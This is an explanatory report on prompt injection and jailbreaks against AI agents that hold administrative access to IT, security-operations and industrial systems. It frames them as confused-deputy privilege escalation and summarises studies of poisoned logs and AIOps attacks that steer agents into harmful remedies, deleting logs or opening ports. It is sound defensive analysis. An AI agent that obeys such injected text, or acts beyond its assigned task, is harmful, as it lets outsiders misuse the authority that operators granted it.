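# Jailbreaks as privilege escalation for AI agents that administer critical systems

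## What an AI administrator can do and how it is manipulated

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on other systems. Some organisations now give agents administrative access, which is permission to change a system's configuration, accounts, software, logs or physical settings. An agent with that access can restart a server, disable an account or rewrite a firewall rule. A person who can steer the agent can do the same things through it without a stolen password. Security engineers use the term privilege escalation for gaining powers one was not authorised to have, and manipulating an agent is now another way to do this.

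In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom write that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Some organisations already exceed these limits.

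### The parts of an agent

The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot restart anything on its own. A surrounding program reads the model's output. When the output is formatted as a tool request, the program runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the job ends.

Four other parts matter for security. The operator's instructions describe the job and its limits, usually in ordinary prose. Tools are the functions the agent can call, from a log search to a full command line. Microsoft, for example, documents an operations agent that can manage every service on its Azure cloud through the command line and programming interfaces. Credentials are the secret keys or tokens that the agent presents to other systems, which use them to determine what to allow, regardless of the operator's instructions. Memory holds notes from earlier jobs, so text that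 the agent reads today can influence what it does next month.

Instructions, user requests, tool results and memories all reach the model through its context window, the text it reads before producing the next piece.

### From an alert to a change

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent handling an ordinary incident. An online service starts responding too slowly soon after a routine software release, and a monitoring system raises an alert. The agent looks up what changed recently and who owns the service. It then runs a few queries, chosen to distinguish between possible causes, on the telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces that systems produce about their own operation). It proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. Before anything changes, other software checks the proposal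 against policy and against conditions that must always hold. The change goes first to a small part of the system, with triggers that reverse it if things get worse.

Nothing in the live system changes until execution. Bilal and colleagues therefore define an agent's level of autonomy by which tools it may read with, which tools it may write with, and which gates it cannot bypass before a write. The definition does not include the model, so the same model can be a log reader in one company and a network administrator in another.

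### Three kinds of deployment

In network and IT operations, agents diagnose faults and, in some deployments, repair them. Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it was running more than 1,300 instances of its Azure SRE Agent and that they had mitigated more than 35,000 incidents. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) According to Microsoft's product page, customers choose the agent's level of autonomy, from recommendations that a person reviews to fully automated responses. The 35,000 figure is good evidence of wide use, but Microsoft did not report what share of those mitigations went ahead without a person's approval.

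Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found 13 evaluated systems that used language models for operational work. Eight only read information, while five proposed changes or executed limited ones, mostly in test environments. Nobody had tested the whole chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback in any of them. Bilal and colleagues add that companies describe some of their internal systems only in product documents, or not at all, so actual use may be more advanced than the published research shows.

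A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. Much of the work is sorting alerts, most of which are false. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built an agent for the first stage of that work. One call to a language model chooses which log queries to run, another summarises the results, and a third judges the alert malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of another round. The same model judged alerts significantly more accurately inside this workflow than without it. The test was small, using logs from one web server and an invented alert. The agent changed nothing in the systems it examined.

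Working SOCs allow AI more autonomy. In Darktrace's survey of security professionals, *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, 70% said their SOC lets AI act with human approval, 14% said it lets AI take some remedial actions independently, and 13% said it lets AI only make recommendations. Independent action was reported by 18% of chief information security officers but only 9% of threat analysts, who are closer to the work. Darktrace sells such products, and its question covered all kinds of AI, including older machine learning that doesn't process prose, so the 14% figure doesn't measure how many SOCs have an unsupervised language model. SOCs may also use AI informally. According to Elastic's page on the *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, 79% of SOCs use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

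The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* suggests that an agent in a security operations centre (SOC) could reasonably run several response playbooks at once and start automated recovery. The directorate wants a human to approve destructive or irreversible steps, such as restoring a system from an earlier state.

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing. The clearest published case of a language-model agent near such equipment comes from science. *Status of Osprey*, by Hellert, Martino and colleagues, describes an agent framework at seven particle accelerator facilities of the US Department of Energy. An operator asks for a measurement in plain language and the agent writes the code for it. Software screens the code for risky patterns, and the operator approves, edits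 or rejects it. Before any command reaches the machine, further software checks it against a list of permitted channels and value limits and refuses it if it falls outside them. The agent does execute actions, but only one approved action at a time. At one facility, a single request led to a complete magnet measurement and cut preparation effort roughly a hundredfold.

The evidence from commercial plants is thinner. *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Russ Ford, 2026), an article from the automation company Honeywell, contrasts two of the company's projects. At a refinery in Port Arthur, a tool warns operators of likely alarms up to ten minutes ahead and suggests responses. At Borouge's petrochemical site in Ruwais, in the United Arab Emirates, an AI agent in a pilot found and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight. PROCESS Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof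 of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* reports that the pilot ran in live production. Honeywell does not say whether a language model made the decisions. If none did, the pilot still shows how much authority a plant will give software, but the manipulation described below may not apply to it.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types text into a web form, and the database behind the form executes part of it as a command. Developers stopped this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that language models have no equivalent. A model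 receives one sequence of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Nothing in that process distinguishes the operator's sentences from the sentences in a log file.

Developers can use delimiters, labels or warnings to distinguish instructions from other text, and train models to give the marked instructions priority. These measures make attacks harder but do not create a hard security boundary, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts it, because the marks are also text that the model has to interpret.

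Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. Imagine an ideal observer who sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text, a list of numbers, and has to guess whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

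½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. With a TV of 0.9, even the ideal observer is wrong 5% of the time. At the model's input some overlap is certain, because a word such as "delete" gets the same numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where the surrounding text has altered the numbers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. A sceptic should press on that assumption.

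From this and two further steps they conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control, which they define as the property that decisions such as authorising a tool may depend on what untrusted text means, but never on how someone has encoded it. This property is a bare minimum, because a model could satisfy it and still obey a plainly worded instruction that an attacker had left in a support ticket. The theorem gives no attack success rate, and an imperfect defence can still be useful. It also does not cover designs in which software outside the model, called a policy gate, allows or refuses each action the model proposes.

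Perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop every attack either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points to attacks in which the agent follows no outside instruction but puts false data into the details of a command it had good reason to issue.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection means getting an attacker's instructions into the text a model reads. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the agent, for instance through its chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in data the agent processes, such as a log or a web page, and the attacker needs no access to the agent. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a sentence in a CV, and the model in the recruitment system acts on it as if the recruiter had written it. The five countries' agencies describe a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download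 malware.

A jailbreak is input that makes a model do what its training or its operator's instructions tell it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions from the wrong source, whether or not they ask for something it should refuse. An injected instruction may contain a jailbreak, but an attacker targeting an AI administrator often does not need one. Deleting a log or opening a port is normal work for such an agent, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests is unlikely to refuse it.

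The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider without IT privileges asks for an update and adds a request to delete the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both. This would count as a jailbreak only if the operator had instructed the agent to refuse such requests, but the logs are deleted in either case.

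### Privilege escalation and the confused deputy

In ordinary privilege escalation, someone with a limited account exploits a software flaw or a careless setting to gain greater rights. Attackers often combine several small weaknesses. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a chain of a harmless-looking misconfiguration, excessive permissions and a minor flaw. Defenders can stop such an attack by fixing any weakness it depends on.

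The insider with the update agent gained no new account rights, and the agent's account did only what the organisation had permitted. A program with legitimate authority is called a confused deputy, after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), when someone without that authority induces the program to use it on their behalf.

Hardy's deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. It belonged to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could name a file in which the compiler would write debugging information. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that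 the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy argues that no single line of the compiler was at fault. It could not refuse to write to every file in the system directory, since some users had a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of forbidden names would have needed updating for each new sensitive file. The compiler was vulnerable because it carried authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, with "no way to keep them apart." Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who has no capability for the billing records cannot supply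 one.

An AI administrator is in the same position as the compiler, but it is harder to repair. The compiler had one routine for writing statistics and another for writing debugging output, and its programmers lacked only a way to tell the operating system which authority each routine should use. A language model has no separate routine for the operator's instructions, and it may not reliably detect that a request came from a stranger's log entry. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, whose weakness designers can reduce but not remove.

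David C suggests that anyone deciding whether to grant the access consider the worst that could happen if an attacker could use the agent's tools directly. By that measure, the agent's permissions determine how much damage is possible, which is why the five countries' agencies insist on least privilege, giving each user or program only the permissions its current task needs. He concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

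## Deciding what kind of threat a manipulated agent is

An organisation that gives an agent administrative access has to decide which of its existing defences should cover manipulation. If manipulation is a form of privilege escalation, the engineers who manage accounts and permissions should handle it. If a manipulated agent is more like a compromised employee, the insider threat programme should handle it, since that programme deals with harm done through access the organisation granted. The two teams use different controls, so the classification affects which ones the organisation applies.

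### Two meanings of privilege

Engineers normally attach privilege to an account. On a Linux server, a user might exploit a bug to reach another user's files (horizontal escalation) or to take over the root account, which controls the whole machine (vertical escalation). Manipulating an agent does not change its account's permissions, but two research groups have still applied the term "privilege escalation" to agents. They disagree about what the attacker gains.

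Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, treat privilege as what the model is willing to do. A model that can write malware or delete a database may refuse to do so because of its training or its operator's instructions. A jailbreak removes the refusal and lets the attacker use those abilities. On this view, the jailbreak itself is the escalation, even though it changes no system permissions.

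Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, look at the task instead. They start from a user's query q and the smallest set of actions that would fulfil it, T(q). As an agent a works, it passes through a series of states S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, and in each state it issues a set of actions, Tₐ(Sᵢ). Privilege escalation has occurred if, for some agent a, state Sᵢ and action τ,

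τ ∈ Tₐ(Sᵢ) and τ ∉ T(q)

In words, an agent did something the job did not require. An action is a tool call or a message to another agent, including all its details, so using the right tool on the wrong target also counts. In one smart-home test, the owner asked an agent to give a daughter access to the front door. An attacker had tampered with the message containing her ID, and the agent gave the attacker access, even though it used the planned tools in the planned order.

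Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted software kit and that agents exceed their task only when hostile outside input prompts them to. They also assume that a single agent is trustworthy, although in a multi-agent system, third-party agents may carry malicious instructions. The attacker knows how the system is built but cannot alter the model or interfere with the software as it runs. The assumption about outside input matters because the formula alone would also count an honest mistake, such as an unnecessary restart.

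The set T(q) is a harder problem. Ji and colleagues call it "oracle-defined", meaning that it assumes someone knows the right answer, and they acknowledge that defenders often don't know it in advance. The set is obvious for a request to read one message, but if the request is to find out why a service is slow, the necessary actions depend on what the agent discovers, and two competent engineers might choose different ones. A strict reading of the definition would count one redundant log query as an escalation. The definition works better for judging an attack afterwards than for blocking one, and the policy gate Ji and colleagues built enforces fixed rules instead.

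### Three cases

Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers. Its account can delete logs and open firewall ports, but the operator has told it to refuse any request to delete logs. An employee asks it to summarise a support ticket from an outsider. The ticket contains a jailbreak, and the agent deletes the logs. Both research groups would call this escalation, because the model did something it should have refused and because summarising a ticket does not require deleting anything.

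If the ticket leads the agent to open a port, the attacker needs no jailbreak, because opening ports is ordinary work for this agent. Nobody has escalated privileges under the definition that Schneier and colleagues use, but the agent has under Ji and colleagues' definition, because the employee asked only for a summary.

The formula gives a different result for the Australian Signals Directorate's update agent, which deleted firewall logs for a user without IT privileges. The agent had not been told to refuse, so there was no jailbreak. The user asked for the deletion in the query, so it belongs to T(q) and the formula does not count it as escalation. Ji and colleagues can hardly intend this, since they list injection by malicious users among the attacks they want to stop. But their formula has no term for what the user is entitled to do. They deal with malicious users separately, by isolating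 each user's history and context from the others'. This keeps a guest's text out of the owner's session, but on its own it does not stop a user from asking for something that only the agent has permission to do.

| Case | Escalation as Schneier and colleagues define it? | Escalation by Ji and colleagues' formula? | Confused deputy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak in a ticket makes the agent delete logs it was told to protect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
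| Text in a ticket makes the agent open a port, with no jailbreak | No | Yes | Yes |
| A user without IT rights asks the agent to delete logs | No | No, read literally | Yes |

In all three cases, someone without authority induced the agent to use its own. A jailbreak can also occur without a confused deputy. For example, an administrator who is entitled to delete logs gains no new power over them by jailbreaking the agent into deleting them.

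Ji and colleagues use "confused deputy" more narrowly, to mean one agent manipulating another. They count this as one of five routes to escalation, alongside malicious user requests, poisoned tool results, poisoned reference databases and unverified third-party agents. In their demonstration, a search agent with no access to a door lock got the lock's agent to open it. This has the same structure as Hardy's compiler story, with an agent in place of the user.

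"Confused deputy" is the more useful description for someone granting administrative access because it covers every row of the table. The narrower labels help with choosing a defence. Training a model to refuse addresses only the jailbreak. Comparing each action with the assigned task would also catch the open port. Catching a user who borrows the agent's rights requires checking that user's own permissions.

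### The promptware kill chain

Manipulating an agent may be only one step in a longer attack. Schneier and colleagues use the word promptware for malicious instructions that behave like malware but run through a language model. They divide such an attack into seven stages, adapting the "kill chain" that defenders use to describe conventional intrusions:

1. Initial access: the attacker's instructions reach the model by prompt injection.
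2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak overcomes the model's refusals.
3. Reconnaissance: the attacker uses the model to find out which data, tools and systems are within reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive in the agent's memory or in stored documents and return in later sessions.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends the agent new instructions over time.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or systems.
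7. Actions on objective: the attacker obtains the result, such as stolen data or a changed system.

An attack can skip stages. For instance, an attacker who already knows the target does not need reconnaissance. But command and control depends on persistence, because something must remain in place to receive new instructions.

The same researchers applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. In their stage-by-stage listing, 22 of these covered four or more stages, though in their summary, they put the total at "at least twenty-one". The 22 include none of the three from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No attack covered more than five stages. Lateral movement appeared in none of the 2023 cases, three from 2024, and eight from 2025 and January 2026. Only two attacks gave the attacker continuing remote control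 through the model itself, and only one included reconnaissance. Outcomes included altered answers, data theft, attacker-supplied code running on a computer, and the transfer of $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet that an AI agent controlled.

The attacks in this sample became longer, but over the same years AI products gained memory, tools and permissions, so attacks could reach more. The researchers also selected prominent cases, mostly involving assistants for office work, programming and web browsing. None of the 36 attacks targeted an agent running a company network, a security operations centre or an industrial plant.

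The count also depends on what qualifies as escalation. The researchers record that stage in 33 of the 36 cases, but their labels for it cover much more than jailbreaks. PIAtlas, the taxonomy of injection techniques in *SoK* (2026), instead classifies "control bypass" and "approval bypass" as descriptions of what the attacker targeted, and two labels about retrieved documents as delivery channels. Sixteen of the 33 cases carry labels that PIAtlas reclassifies in one of these ways. Removing the escalation stage from those 16 leaves seven of the 22 longer attacks with fewer than four stages. Bypassing an approval step may still count as escalation, since it is closer to ordinary privilege escalation than a jailbreak is, but the researchers are then counting two different things under one heading.

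The Berkman Klein Center's *Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) quotes the researchers, who recommend a defence that "assumes initial access will occur" and breaks the chain at a later stage. Defenders can limit escalation, reconnaissance and persistence, disrupt the attacker's control channel, and restrict what the agent may do. This advice is sensible because models cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

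An attack on an AI administrator, however, may have few stages at which defenders can stop it. If the agent can already open a port, the attacker needs only initial access and the final action. Three of the 36 attacks had just those two stages. They altered what an assistant told its users, or helped with phishing and data theft. Against an agent with administrative access, an equally short attack could change a firewall, and after initial access, only restrictions on the agent's actions could prevent it.

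### Testing the insider comparison

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider threat, because the agent can take data or disable defences through legitimate access while appearing to work normally. A manipulated agent also fits the US government's definitions, which Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) reduce to two elements in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*: the insider has authorised access and does something damaging, "wittingly or unwittingly".

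Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders. Their memo concerns models that pursue goals their deployers did not intend, which is a different problem from manipulation by an attacker. The claim is still worth testing against the controls organisations use on people.

*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, divides defences against insiders into three groups. Organisations apply pre-trust measures, such as vetting, before granting access, and in-trust measures, such as continuous monitoring, afterwards. Foundations, such as governance, support both. RUSI expects the same basic principles to apply to AI insiders. Carnegie Mellon University has published more detailed lists of practices, beginning with *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection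 of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005).

Employers vet applicants because past conduct is some guide to how they will behave. The nearest equivalent for an agent is testing before deployment, which Pistillo and colleagues want done in the conditions where the agent will work. Unlike vetting officers, testers can put copies of the same agent through the same situation as often as they like. But a manipulated agent does harm because of text it had not read when it was tested, so a clean record is little guide to how it will respond to that text. A new version of the model is also, in effect, a new applicant, so Pistillo and colleagues want the model's reliability checked continuously as well as at purchase. The Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* similarly recommends monitoring of people that begins with the hiring process.

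The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Insider Threat* advises closer monitoring when a person appears to have the interest, motive and ability to do harm. With a manipulated agent, the interest and motive belong to someone else, who may be unknown to the organisation, so there is no grievance or sudden debt for a colleague to notice. That leaves ability, which for an agent depends largely on its permissions. The closest human parallel is an employee whom an attacker has deceived. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Aviv Nahum of the company Above Security describes insiders who are "completely unaware that they are helping an attacker".

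**Deterrence.** The threat of dismissal or prosecution deters some employees from abusing their access, but it has no effect on a model following an injected instruction. It could still deter the person behind the attack if investigators can find them, though a confused deputy makes this harder. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent relies on, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because they record the trusted agent's identity. Deterrence is most likely to work against an employee who uses the agent's rights, if the logs also record who made the request.

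Cappelli and colleagues put periodic security training for all staff first on their list. Developers can also train models to resist manipulation, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. Ji and colleagues tried an attack on a system whose developers had fine-tuned it this way. In their smart-home scenario, a guest could still get the front door opened. Ji and colleagues judged the attack highly feasible but gave no success rate for that test. People also keep falling for phishing after training, so employees and models differ less in whether training fails than in who can correct the weakness. A manager can retrain an employee after an incident, while a company that rents a model usually depends on the supplier and can change only the instructions, which an attacker may be able to override.

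**Dismissal.** The Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* tells employers to deactivate computer access when they terminate someone's employment. An organisation can easily do the same to an agent by revoking its credentials, with no notice period or resentful colleague to deal with. But this doesn't remove the cause of the harm, as dismissing a dishonest employee does, because the attacker is still at large and the malicious text is still in the ticket or log. A replacement agent built on the same model may read that text and do the same thing.

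A manipulated agent can finish a harmful job before anyone opens an investigation. Insider-threat programmes can take time to build a case, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that some human spies have gone undetected for decades. Nahum complains that most organisations still reconstruct events only after the human resources or legal department raises a concern. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring. A control that acts before each change is therefore more valuable than an investigation afterwards.

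Bribing one administrator does not make the others bribable, but if a company runs many instances of an agent with the same model and instructions, an input that manipulates one may well manipulate the rest. This weakens separation of duties, the practice of requiring two people to complete a sensitive action, because two copies of a model do not provide two independent judgements. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests approval by multiple agents for actions with moderate stakes, and also human approval when the stakes are high. Approval by multiple agents offers much less protection if they all share the same weakness and read the same malicious text.

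The comparison with human insiders therefore fails mainly for controls that depend on character, such as vetting and deterrence. Cappelli and colleagues' 2005 list also includes least privilege, strict account management, and logging. These controls limit or record access regardless of the insider's character, and they apply to an agent with little change. The list also advises extra caution with system administrators, a group that includes an AI administrator.

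### Whether existing practice is enough

Some security professionals think established practice can handle most of the risk from agents. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, says companies can monitor agents, constrain their permissions, detect unusual behaviour and build stronger safeguards. He accepts that this will reduce capability and speed somewhat, and calls that "a familiar cybersecurity challenge". Hartman and the other experts were responding to incidents in which AI agents had hacked their way onto the open internet. They were not discussing AI administrators manipulated by an outsider, so their confidence does not necessarily extend to that case. Even so, the measures Hartman names are the ones that apply best when a manipulated agent is treated as an insider threat.

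Others say that existing insider-threat programmes overlook AI agents. CISA revised its guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026. Its new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports, but does not treat agents as possible insiders. Several practitioners told SecureWorld that this was the more urgent gap. Rex Booth of SailPoint would count AI agents as insiders alongside contractors and partners, and Morey Haber of BeyondTrust warned about agents with broad, persistent permissions. Both companies sell identity security products, so they have a commercial interest in drawing attention to the gap. Haber recommends familiar remedies, namely least privilege, access that lasts only as long as needed, and analysis of behaviour.

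*The Unwitting Accomplice Behind the Modern Insider Threat*, from ISACA, the professional association for IT governance, takes a similar position. It recommends the insider risk framework of the UK's National Protective Security Authority, although the framework does not specifically address AI agents. It also says that investigators will need the same detection and forensic skills for an agent as for a person.

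The five countries' cyber security agencies express both views in one document. They tell organisations to manage agents within established security frameworks, because AI systems are fundamentally IT systems that run on ordinary hardware and networks. They also warn that governance designed for people does "not always translate effectively" to autonomous agents, and that standards and security tools for agents are immature. These statements are compatible. Security teams already know how to manage an agent's account, network connections and logs, but some rules depend on people using judgement, fearing punishment or sensing that a request is odd, and a model can't be relied on to do the same.

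There is little evidence about how much damage remains once an organisation has applied all the familiar controls well. Hartman relies on professional judgement, Pistillo and colleagues argue from definitions, and neither compares organisations that have tried the two approaches. The practical gap is clearer, because an insider programme can call on security, human resources and legal staff when an employee causes concern, but an agent has no personnel file and may have no obvious manager. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk.

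## Finding the inputs an attacker can write to

An attacker who manipulates an agent from outside has to get words or numbers into one of its inputs. Whoever is responsible for the agent's risk therefore needs to list those inputs, who can write to each, and which changes the agent could make after reading it. An ordinary access review does not produce this list because it covers only people with accounts, and someone without an account can still write to an input. For example, a stranger who mistypes a password on a public website adds an entry to the login log.

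### Building the inventory

The list should cover everything that can enter the model's context window. Log queries and user requests are obvious entries. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes others that are easier to miss: rule files, the descriptions of the agent's tools, summaries of earlier parts of a job, memories from previous jobs, and material that one agent hands to another.

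Each field in a log needs to be checked separately, because a single entry can mix values set by the server with values supplied by an outsider. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives examples from cloud storage. Whoever stores or requests a file chooses its name, and the visitor's software supplies the request parameters and the text that identifies the software. The cloud provider records these values as received, so even a log that nobody has tampered with can contain text written by an attacker. Decoys, which defenders set up to attract intruders, increase the exposure because an intruder who can write to one can expect a defender to read the result.

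Bilal and colleagues divide an operations agent's surroundings into four trust zones:

- **Untrusted inputs:** tickets, outside documents, chat transcripts and log lines that users can influence.
- **Semi-trusted evidence stores:** internal runbooks (written procedures for known problems), incident reports and reference configurations. These are valuable, but they may be out of date or someone may have tampered with them.
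- **Privileged tools:** the interfaces through which the agent changes other systems.
- **Verification and governance:** policies, validators, approvals and audit records, which the model must not be able to bypass.

Under Bilal and colleagues' rule, untrusted text may suggest a hypothesis but must not drive a change without an independent check. Their review classes tickets and runbooks as advisory and telemetry as "mixed", but applying these labels takes some judgement. A ticket that any customer can open belongs with the untrusted inputs, while one that only the network team can open may deserve more trust. The inventory should record who can write to each input as well as the type of document.

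An attacker can also write to an input indirectly. A runbook may quote a customer's email, and an agent's memory may contain a conclusion it drew from a web page. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the limits its source placed on its use. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

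The software around the model should attach such labels when a tool returns its result, since an attacker can write a false statement of origin into the text itself. Summaries are harder to label, because if a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, a single log line from a stranger makes the whole summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the origin of each claim.

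The column on possible actions should cover every tool the agent can use while the attacker's input, or anything derived from it, is in the model's context. A support ticket, for example, can influence any of those tools because the model reads everything in one context. The ticket's influence is limited to the reply only if the agent has no other tools in that session or software outside the model blocks them. The column should also include things the agent might fail to do. Bilal and colleagues list planted documents that make a model refuse repeatedly, which can stop it from handling an incident.

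### Misleading a model that reads security logs

An outsider with no credentials can get a security operations centre's language model to read their text by sending traffic that the organisation's public servers log. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured how often such text changed a model's judgement. The study assumes an attacker who knows that a language model reads the logs but does not know its instructions and cannot alter stored entries. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, could not run commands, call tools or delete evidence, so every successful attack in the study produced a wrong judgement rather than a change to a system.

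The researchers asked the model to label log entries, summarise incidents and recommend a response. For each test they generated 200 artificial entries, 120 recording attacks and 80 recording harmless traffic. In each attack entry, they added manipulative text to one field that outsiders control. The text was a blunt order to disregard instructions, a false claim of authority, an imitation of the system's own formatting, or text made to look encoded. An attempt succeeded if the model labelled the attack benign, left it out of the summary or played it down, or advised against acting on it.

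Pandey and Bhujang compared an undefended model with three defences. The first marked each field and told the model that the field's contents were untrusted data. The second added a keyword filter to the marking, and the third combined the marking with fixed forms for the model's answer, such as a choice of three labels. Across all tasks and kinds of text, the average attack success rate was 26.6% with no defence, 17.3% with marking alone, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed forms.

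Those averages make the defences look stronger than they are, because they include kinds of text that rarely or never worked. Blunt orders never got an attack labelled benign, and encoded-looking text failed in every test. An attacker can avoid the methods that fail, so the table gives the success rate of whichever kind of text worked best in each case.

| Defence | Labelling entries | Summarising incidents | Recommending a response |
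|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking plus keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking plus fixed answer forms | 33% | 38% | 20% |

With 120 attack entries per test, the main rates have a margin of error of about seven to nine percentage points, so some differences between the defences may be due to chance. The rise from 17% to 33% in the labelling task is less likely to be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang explain that fixed forms constrain the answer only after the model has read the false claim of authority. They did not test the filter and the fixed forms together.

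Summaries were the most vulnerable because the model had to decide what to leave out. In the summary test where the attacker succeeded most often, the model omitted the attack, softened the description or concluded that nothing needed doing. It never explicitly called an attack benign, so software that looked only for a "benign" label would have missed almost every success. A misleading summary can delay the response even when the model has no tools, because the analyst who reads it sees no reason to act.

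The study covers one small model from 2024, artificial logs, and attackers who could not adjust their text after seeing the result. Its percentages may not hold for newer models, since such figures can date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings, and it predicted that blunt orders would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended labelling model, but the real rate was zero.

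A larger benchmark found higher rates. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three production models with 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained manipulative text. The attacks aimed to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Without added defences, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and up to 88.2%. Attacks spread over several entries, which can escape a filter that inspects each entry alone, succeeded 76.4% of the time. These rates can't be compared directly with Pandey and Bhujang's because the test material and scoring differ.

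Karanjai and colleagues also combined input filtering, stronger instructions and checks on the output. This reduced successful attacks by 90.4% but left a residual rate of 8.4%. That is a large improvement, though an outsider can usually send more than one request to a public server. If every attempt had an independent 8.4% chance, ten attempts would give

1 − (1 − 0.084)¹⁰ ≈ 0.58

or a 58% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one text may resist similar ones, so the calculation only illustrates why a low rate per attempt is not enough.

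### Misleading an agent that repairs systems

Agents that repair systems can make changes based on a wrong judgement. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this risk in AIOps (AI for IT operations). Their agents, from the research benchmark AIOpsLab, could read logs, metrics and traces (records of a request's path through a system), run shell commands and submit a remedy. The researchers deployed them on three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service.

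The researchers' attack tool, AIOpsDoom, used only the application's public interface, with no privileged access or prior knowledge of the target. It was designed to make the agent choose one of three harmful remedies: adding an untrusted software source, rolling back to a version with a known flaw, or weakening a security setting. The planted text paired a plausible but false explanation of a fault with the harmful remedy.

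Pasquini and colleagues ran all 36 combinations of two agent designs, two models, three applications and three remedies five times each, for 180 trials. They reported an average success rate of 90%, though their breakdown of failures lists 20, which would make it 89%. Success was 97% on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel service. It was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1.

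The 90% success rate measures how often the remedy the agent chose matched the attacker's, as judged by another language model. The researchers checked 20 of that model's verdicts by hand and found no errors. In some deployments a person would review the remedy before anyone applied it, but they might not catch the problem, because the agents often made the false diagnosis more credible by adding accurate details about the system.

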